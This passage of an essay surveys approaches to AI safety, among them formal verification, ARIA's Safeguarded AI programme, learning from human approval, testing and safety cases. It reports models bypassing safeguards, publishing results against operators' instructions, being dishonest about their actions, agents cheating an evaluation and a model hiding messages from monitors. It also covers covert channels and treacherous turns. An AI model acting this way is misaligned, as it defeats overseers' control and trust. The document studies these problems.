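Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that people can prove things about symbols but not about the physical world. One of his examples is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to check its software for internal faults. They didn't prove that the lander would survive the landing, or even that its computer wouldn't short-circuit. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

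He thought the most serious AI threats were much harder to model. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, he argued, someone would have to simulate its effects on a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A model would also need data to start from. When scientists at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the data took up 1.4 million gigabytes.

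Proponents replied that Dickson was criticising a more ambitious proposal than theirs. Omohundro said he had never suggested that a machine should work out which DNA is safe. A board of experts would approve a list of sequences, and engineers would prove that the synthesis machine can't make anything else. That theorem is much easier to prove because it covers only the machine and the list. The board still has to get the biology right, including what a customer could make by joining several approved sequences.

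Nora Ammann, another co-author, defended more ambitious uses in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argued that a model needs to be sound but doesn't need to be exact. An engineer can correctly claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without knowing the exact temperature. Ammann suggested that scientists could similarly guarantee that a virus won't infect people by checking that none of its proteins can help it through the surface of a human cell. The test would reject some harmless and useful sequences. She acknowledged that it is beyond current abilities. It also would not cover poisons, which can harm people without infecting them.

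Soundness is a good answer to the demand for a complete simulation. But a modeller can always make a model sound by allowing more possibilities, and nothing useful follows from a model that allows too many, as with the valve that may never shut. In a comment on Ammann's post, a critic who had attended the workshop where the 2024 paper originated called the proposal vaporware and said it was "risible" to claim that sound models could be both feasible and informative. Others thought this unfair, since the paper was less than a year old and projects to test the idea had just begun.

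Ammann also proposed a backup for when the model is wrong. A monitor compares what happens with what the model allows, and hands control to a simpler, more cautious system if the two don't match. In the tank, sensor error alone can make two readings differ by up to 2 cm. If the reading rises by more than that while the valve is supposed to be shut, something outside the model has happened, and the monitor can start an emergency pump. The critic thought monitoring was an excellent idea but said a real guarantee would make it pointless. That takes "guarantee" too literally, since the theorem always depended on the model. But he is right that the extra protection comes from ordinary engineering.

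A backup also lets designers use proofs that cover a shorter time. Before each step, the gatekeeper checks that the backup could still keep the system safe afterwards, so it doesn't have to prove that the network's whole plan is safe. This works well for the tank because shutting the valve is nearly always safe. It works less well for a system that has no safe way to stop, or that can do its damage in one step, for example by persuading someone to disconnect the monitor.

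Dalrymple and colleagues had a more general reply to the claim that the world is too complicated. They argued that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if the world is predictable enough for that, people should be able to build accurate enough models of it. But the AI needs to predict the results of only one successful plan, while the defender's model has to cover every plan the AI might try.

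They also pointed out that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write a model even when nobody can prove much from it, but stating the assumptions doesn't make them any more likely to be true.

Both sides agree on many of the limits. Ammann recommends the approach for electrical grids and supply chains, which scientists understand well, but not for chatbots, because she thinks nobody could formally specify safety for something as open-ended as natural language. One commenter asked how anyone could build the sound model of human psychology needed to prove that an AI won't manipulate people. Ammann would keep such an AI away from people and pass on only answers that a verifier has checked.

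Even a correct answer could contain a hidden message. If 1,024 schedules for a power grid all meet the specification, an AI can convey 10 bits of information by choosing one of them, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit.

Dickson's last objection is that even if a buyer can check a proof about a DNA synthesiser, she doesn't know that the synthesiser on her bench matches the one in the proof. It could have a manufacturing defect or a secret modification. The problem is worse with a chatbot, since the user can't inspect the computer sending the answers. He concluded that such proofs would require continuous physical inspection. Dalrymple and colleagues propose building machines from simple parts that reveal tampering, such as sensors and memory. This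 could reduce the inspection needed, but somebody would still have to show that the parts work.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

AI companies had published very little work of this kind when the idea was named. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) examined 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It put only two in the category that includes formal proofs.

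The largest test of the idea was to be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's government-funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 paper, started it that year. He planned to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy grids and clinical trials. He hoped this would persuade people to release powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

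ARIA had set aside £18 million for an organisation to develop the machine learning that the plan needed. In November 2025 it announced that it had cancelled this part of the plan. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI companies' models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon be able to do much of the work. The money went towards software for writing and checking formal models.

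ARIA later dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the original plan assumed that developers might not make dangerous AI openly available, which events had proved wrong. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Ammann succeeded him as director. Ammann (2026) adds in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient and is due to end in 2027.

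ARIA's newer projects are closer to seL4 than to the energy grid. ARIA invites teams to use AI to build security software with machine-checked proofs of its most important properties. The teams work in eight-week periods, and a separate team attacks the results. This approach has a good precedent in an American military research programme, where seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks, including on a helicopter.

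ARIA changed course because of the speed of AI progress and the difficulty of getting people to adopt gatekeepers. It didn't report that the physical models had proved inadequate, so the change doesn't show that the original plan would have failed. But it leaves Dickson's main objection largely untested, because the programme has moved to software, where people already knew that proofs work.

### If machines write the proofs

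Proofs of large programs have been rare mainly because they take so much skilled labour. Klein and colleagues spent about 11 person-years on work specific to the seL4 proof. At that rate, a proof for 30 million lines of code, fewer than the Linux kernel now has, would take about 38,000 person-years, even if the work grew only in proportion to the length.

AI systems may change this. According to Ammann's reply to her critics, they went from proving 26% of the problems in miniF2F, a collection of competition mathematics problems in formal language, to 63% in about a year. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a Chinese model, reached 88.9% in April 2025. OpenAI's machine-checked theorem about matrix multiplication suggests that AI systems have since gone well beyond competition problems.

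Competition problems are short and come with exact statements, while a proof about a kernel needs thousands of connected facts. Klein and colleagues spent most of their effort finding and proving conditions that must hold throughout the program, like the 89 cm limit in the tank. An AI can propose such conditions without anyone trusting it, because the checker rejects any that don't work. Dalrymple also expects proof checkers to be harder to cheat than tests. A program can pass a test by memorising its cases, but a proof has to cover every case.

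None of this ensures that the specification is right. Suppose an engineer asks an AI for a sorting program and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, and the AI can prove it. The engineer also has to specify that the output contains exactly the same items as the input. Such an omission is easy to notice in the specification of a sorting program, but much harder to notice in the 4,900 lines of seL4's abstract specification.

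That specification took about four person-months to write, roughly a thirtieth of the time spent on the kernel's own proof. If AI did all the proving, most of the human work would disappear, and people's trust would rest on the small part that remained. In her revised plan for the programme, Ammann expects that as machines produce more proofs, trust will become concentrated in specifications and assumptions, and she wants tools that help people examine them. She also considers it an open problem how someone who receives a proof can know that it applies to the system in question.

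AI may also help with specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to find cases where two proposed specifications conflict. For the tank, it might find that one version permits an empty tank and another doesn't, and the engineer would immediately see which one she wanted. Dickson doubts that AI will help as much with modelling the physical world, where a checker can't settle whether a proposed model is true. He expects major help there only from systems more capable than human experts, and that help would come too late to make those same systems safe.

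## Can testing and learning from people do the work instead?

As an alternative to HRAD, Daniel Dewey wanted developers to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. This approach needs neither a proof about the finished system nor an exact theory of reasoning. Dewey drew heavily on Paul Christiano's writing but didn't claim to represent Christiano's whole approach.

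### Learning to reason from people

Developers usually train a system by rewarding results. A program rewarded for reducing a hospital's overtime bill works out its own way of planning the nurses' shifts, and it might find that recording night shifts as training days reduces the bill. Dewey wanted to train the reasoning itself. A program that had learned to plan as a good manager does would check who is available, apply the rules on rest and compare a few rotas. If it also planned to relabel shifts, a person reading its steps would object to that one.

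Dewey argued that such a system could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people endorse. People don't usually endorse searching for odd cases where the score is high but the outcome is bad, so the system wouldn't look for them. It could also learn the rules of thumb and sanity checks that people use when they don't know which theory of knowledge or decision-making is right. Its designers wouldn't have to notice and formally solve every important problem of reasoning before building it.

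He also wanted systems to check with people when a situation is unfamiliar, when it's doubtful that people would approve, or when an action could do serious harm. Suppose an assistant clearing disk space finds a folder of photographs that the owner probably no longer wants. If deleting photographs she wants is a thousand times worse than interrupting her, the assistant should ask whenever the chance that she wants them is above 0.1%. It doesn't need a theory of what she values to do this, but it does need a good estimate of that chance. Good estimates can be hard to get in unfamiliar situations, as the Bayesian image classifiers that did badly on noisy pictures show.

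Christiano argued that such a system could tolerate a lot of error. It would need "only the vaguest understanding of humans" to guess that they would not approve of it killing the user. He pictured the possible interpretations of human preferences as a landscape, with the right one inside a massive crater of "good enough" behaviour. A system that starts anywhere in the crater will ask people what to do and avoid manipulating them, and their answers will move it towards the right interpretation.

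If Christiano is right, errors in a system's understanding of people will shrink, as electrical noise does in a chain of logic gates. But this works only while the system asks honest questions and accepts the answers. A system rewarded for gaining people's approval may gain it more easily by misleading them.

Dewey was only about 75% confident that this route looked more promising than HRAD. He thought a system far more capable than people might be much harder to align if it used learned rules instead of formally specified ones. He also thought parts of HRAD, such as logical uncertainty, might be necessary, although he considered this unlikely. He called his own arguments loose because researchers had done little work on the subject.

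Dewey expected that if developers did need more theory, some early systems would fail in ways that revealed the need. He admitted that these failures might be too rare or come too late, or that researchers might not connect them with the missing theory. Some failures would not appear early at all, such as what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it is capable enough to do otherwise.

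### What tests can't show

Soares, writing for MIRI in 2015, called extensive testing "essential, but not sufficient". He thought designers also needed to understand how a powerful search works and why they should expect it to produce only satisfactory solutions. He gave the circuit that worked as a radio as an example of a solution that testers would have missed.

Even under ideal conditions, it takes a huge number of tests to establish that a system's failure rate is very low. Suppose a system completes 10,000 tests without a serious failure. If its true failure rate were 3 in 10,000, the chance of passing every test would be 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If people use the system a million times a day, there could still be about 300 serious failures a day. To lower the limit to one in a billion, the testers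 would need about three billion tests without a failure.

This calculation assumes that the tests resemble the situations in which people will use the system. Soares's reply to Dewey included a kind of failure that breaks this assumption, in which what the system pursues may match its designers' intentions while it is weak but stop matching once it is more capable. For example, developers might train a system to raise customers' satisfaction ratings. While it can only write answers, it has to raise the ratings by helping customers. A later version that can edit the ratings database could raise them without helping anyone, and tests of the earlier version would contain no examples of this.

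Soares thought theory could help designers know where to look for problems. He guessed that neural network researchers could have got quite far without probability theory, but that without the concept of a prior, they could not have found things their systems can never learn by checking where the prior is zero. This benefit is plausible, but it is as much a reason to develop better tests as to develop a complete theory of reasoning.

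### Capable systems built without a theory

By 2026 developers had built very capable systems without an exact theory of intelligence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) discusses one that can work alone for very long periods. Its developers did not design it by approximating AIXI, yet it disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

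Engineers can evidently get at least this far with partial theory and a lot of experiment, which settles part of the question about capability. Soares had expected this but thought such systems would be much harder to align, so the evidence doesn't refute him.

OpenAI's account of the same model is mixed evidence on reliability. During limited internal use, the model behaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had not revealed. Earlier models tended to stop when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying to get past it. In one case, it published results outside the company although its operators had told it to share them only internally.

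OpenAI found that each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to a result nobody would have approved. This is a problem for Dewey's argument, which relied on people endorsing the steps. But in another case the model wrote in its reasoning that it was bypassing a safeguard, so a person who read the reasoning could have objected.

OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and introduced a monitor that follows a whole run instead of judging single actions. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained the new model to retain them better. It then replayed a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity.

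This is very close to what Dewey hoped for, because developers learned from an early failure and improved the system. It worked because few people were using the model and the damage was small. OpenAI also concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, which was Soares's point.

More serious failures followed. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. RL is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it checked the models' behaviour and its own safeguards.

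In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision. The model did worse on alignment tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It was not always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes acted without asking permission or used outside services when this might be unsafe.

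Here the tests revealed the problem before the public had the model. This fits Soares's 2017 prediction that a serious flaw would most likely produce a system that doesn't work, or one that its developers could tell they shouldn't deploy. But a newer model was less reliable than an older one, so developers can't assume alignment will improve with capability. Cases like this also can't reveal how many faults the tests missed.

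OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. During research it depends heavily on restricting what models can reach, and it considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. David Robinson, who helped write OpenAI's rules for assessing dangerous capabilities, thinks that releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems emerge is no longer good enough, according to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*. He calls for layers of protection like those in nuclear power stations, and for "new science" to keep control of systems that act on their own.

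### Can AI systems do the repairs?

The best evidence for the experimental approach comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked whether AI agents could find training methods that reduce known faults in other models. The ten faults they chose included deception, inventing facts, agreeing with users' false beliefs and obeying harmful requests.

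For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a method, write a short paper about it and use it to train a small model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five public tests, and all five agents could see the scores. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

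Each test score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method closed. If the original model gave honest answers 40% of the time and the trained model did so 70% of the time, the method closed half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of the test scores, which favours methods that work on every test. With two tests, closing 90% of one gap and 10% of the other gives √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, while closing half of each gives 0.5. If a method doesn't improve the result on one of the tests, its overall score is zero.

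The top method for each of the ten faults also improved results on another test the agents had never seen. Methods chosen using that test worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced the fault in almost all comparisons when another AI system tried to provoke it in conversation. When the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not carry over.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the automated figure was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good, the highest score would be about 2.6 standard deviations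 too high by luck.

The agents succeeded mostly by adapting published methods, without a theory of reasoning. This is good evidence that developers who have several good tests for a fault can reduce it without such a theory, but not that they can eliminate it. In two runs on agreement with users' false beliefs, the agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

Most of the models Chen and colleagues trained were small, with 2 to 7 billion parameters. In one larger trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The data raised that version's alignment score to 65%, while the released model scored 72%. But Sonnet had been optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the score. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements in their study would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

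The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and a few disguised a forbidden plan to try to get it past the program that reviewed it. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating, but they warn that an agent that pursued high scores more strongly could manipulate the evaluation.

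Their own list of dangers begins with the faults Soares was worried about, unknown or rare ones for which nobody has a test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a related danger that doesn't depend on any agent cheating. Alignment research includes vague tasks whose results are hard to check, so automated researchers could produce convincing work with a critical error that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would know if the researchers had found no solution, but an undetected error would lead them to believe wrongly that the next system was safe.

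### Safety cases

An engineer can combine tests, theory and proof in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers use safety cases to explain why their most advanced systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

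The water tank shows how one works. The main claim might be that the tank will not flood the room below. The engineer could support it as follows:

- The controller keeps the water at or below 89 cm as long as the valve and sensor work as described. She has a proof of this.
- The valve shuts on time. She has records of 50,000 test closings and a schedule of inspections.
- If the valve jams, an overflow pipe removes water faster than it comes in. She has measured both flows.

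She uses a proof where she can get one and measurements elsewhere, and a critic can see which claim to attack. The safety case covers the grit that jammed the valve, although the proof did not.

An AI developer can argue that a system isn't capable of serious harm, that safeguards would prevent such harm, or that the system would behave well without safeguards. Arguing that a system is incapable of serious harm gets harder as systems improve, and OpenAI now relies heavily on safeguards during training. A theory of how the system reasons would help most in arguing that it will behave well, because good test results are evidence of this only in situations similar to the tests.

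OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL training run. OpenAI's aim is full safety cases, but it doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The guidelines don't cover deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

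A simple version of Dewey's plan conflicts with OpenAI's advice that the programs that grade a model during training should not see its step-by-step reasoning. If they did, the model could learn to leave incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning, and monitors would lose a useful warning. Developers who want to train a model to reason in approved ways therefore need to be able to tell whether training has changed its reasoning or only what it writes down.

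The guidelines also give people several chances to stop a run. A colleague must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety case, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run. After a serious incident, researchers must investigate the cause experimentally and OpenAI must publish the findings.

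Mowshowitz thought fully adopting these practices would be a huge improvement, but he doubted they would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he worried about relying on a list of risks. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* makes the same objection to plans that list worrying scenarios and watch for early signs of each, calling them "incomplete in potentially fatal ways". Kosoy's Plan C has the same weakness.

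In November OpenAI said it was using safety cases and signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models and safeguards. Mowshowitz describes their work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research, one of the four, will examine these claims:

- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
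- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The last claim affects how much the second and third are worth. Suppose an assessor starts with a 10% probability that a model is subversive, and that her checks would detect 90% of subversive models and never flag a good one. If she finds nothing, the probability falls to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.9), or about 1%, by Bayes' theorem. If the checks would detect only 30% of subversive models, it falls only to about 7%. She can't measure the detection rate directly, because she doesn't know which subversive models she has missed. A good account of how models reason could help her estimate it.

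### Did missing theory cause any of these failures?

In July, OpenAI gave practical explanations for the failures: its model did not retain instructions, and its tests covered runs that were too short. It did not attribute the failures to the lack of a theory of logical uncertainty or of decisions. This case therefore does not support Dewey's hope that early failures would point to missing theory.

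But investigators can only report causes for which they have concepts. In the 1840s, doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic had no theory of germs, so no report could have named the lack of that theory as a cause of a patient's death. Ignaz Semmelweis still made doctors wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and the share of mothers who died fell from about 11% in 1846 to about 1% in 1848. He could do this without a theory of germs because deaths were common enough to count and he could see within weeks whether the washing worked. Many doctors rejected his advice, partly because he could not explain it well.

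Developers can treat forgotten instructions the same way, since they can count the cases and try again. This approach would be much harder to use with a failure that happens once and can't be undone. Looking at incidents one at a time is also a poor way to test Soares's claim that a general understanding of reasoning would help against many kinds of failure at once.

### The argument from time

A theory may be necessary but take too long to develop. If researchers need 30 years to develop it and dangerous systems are five years away, a plan that depends on the theory will probably fail. People who think the theory is essential therefore have a reason to delay the systems, while those who think they can do without it will conclude that they should improve their tests.

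MIRI announced in its *April 2024 Newsletter* that public communication and policy were now its main priorities. It had become increasingly pessimistic that humanity would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about an agreement between governments to stop frontier AI development for a very long time. Gretta Duleba, who worked on MIRI's communications, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (2024) that MIRI wanted to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

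MIRI also closed its Agent Foundations team, as Abram Demski reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024). Scott Garrabrant and others left to continue their research independently. MIRI's reason for giving up the work was not that it had decided the theory was unnecessary. An employee speaking only personally wrote under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* that the team had been “a slam dunk at the time” and that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. Soares was still arguing for an international agreement in 2026.

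Dewey also thought HRAD was less likely to apply if advanced AI came soon, because the systems would then resemble the machine learning of 2017. Much of his confidence that HRAD might apply came from the possibility that advanced AI would look very different. The leading systems of 2026 are still trained neural networks, so that possibility now deserves less weight.

AI could reduce the time theorists need. GPT-6 Astra has already improved one of Kosoy and Pathak's theorems, and computers can check formal proofs. But theorists also have to decide whether a definition captures what people care about, which is the kind of vague, hard-to-check task that worries Bowkis and colleagues. Soares anticipated this difficulty in 2015, when he wrote that it is hard to trust an unreliable reasoner to design reliable reasoning.

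By December 2026, OpenAI was proposing to limit how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities, and to let people adjust the limits as they gained confidence in safety methods. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, suggested requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model exceeds each agreed level of capability. They argued that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities far exceeded their understanding. For the first level, they would focus on whether people can still monitor the models, because OpenAI had found that monitoring gets harder as capabilities grow.

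This proposal needs a measure of capability. OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that figures from different laboratories would be hard to compare and that perplexity does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Altman and Brockman left open how to enforce the limits.

Developers have so far accepted only short delays. OpenAI's August pause lasted two weeks, and Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its new advanced models by six weeks. Developers can improve their monitoring or retrain a model in that time, but MIRI's researchers worked on their theory for years without completing it.
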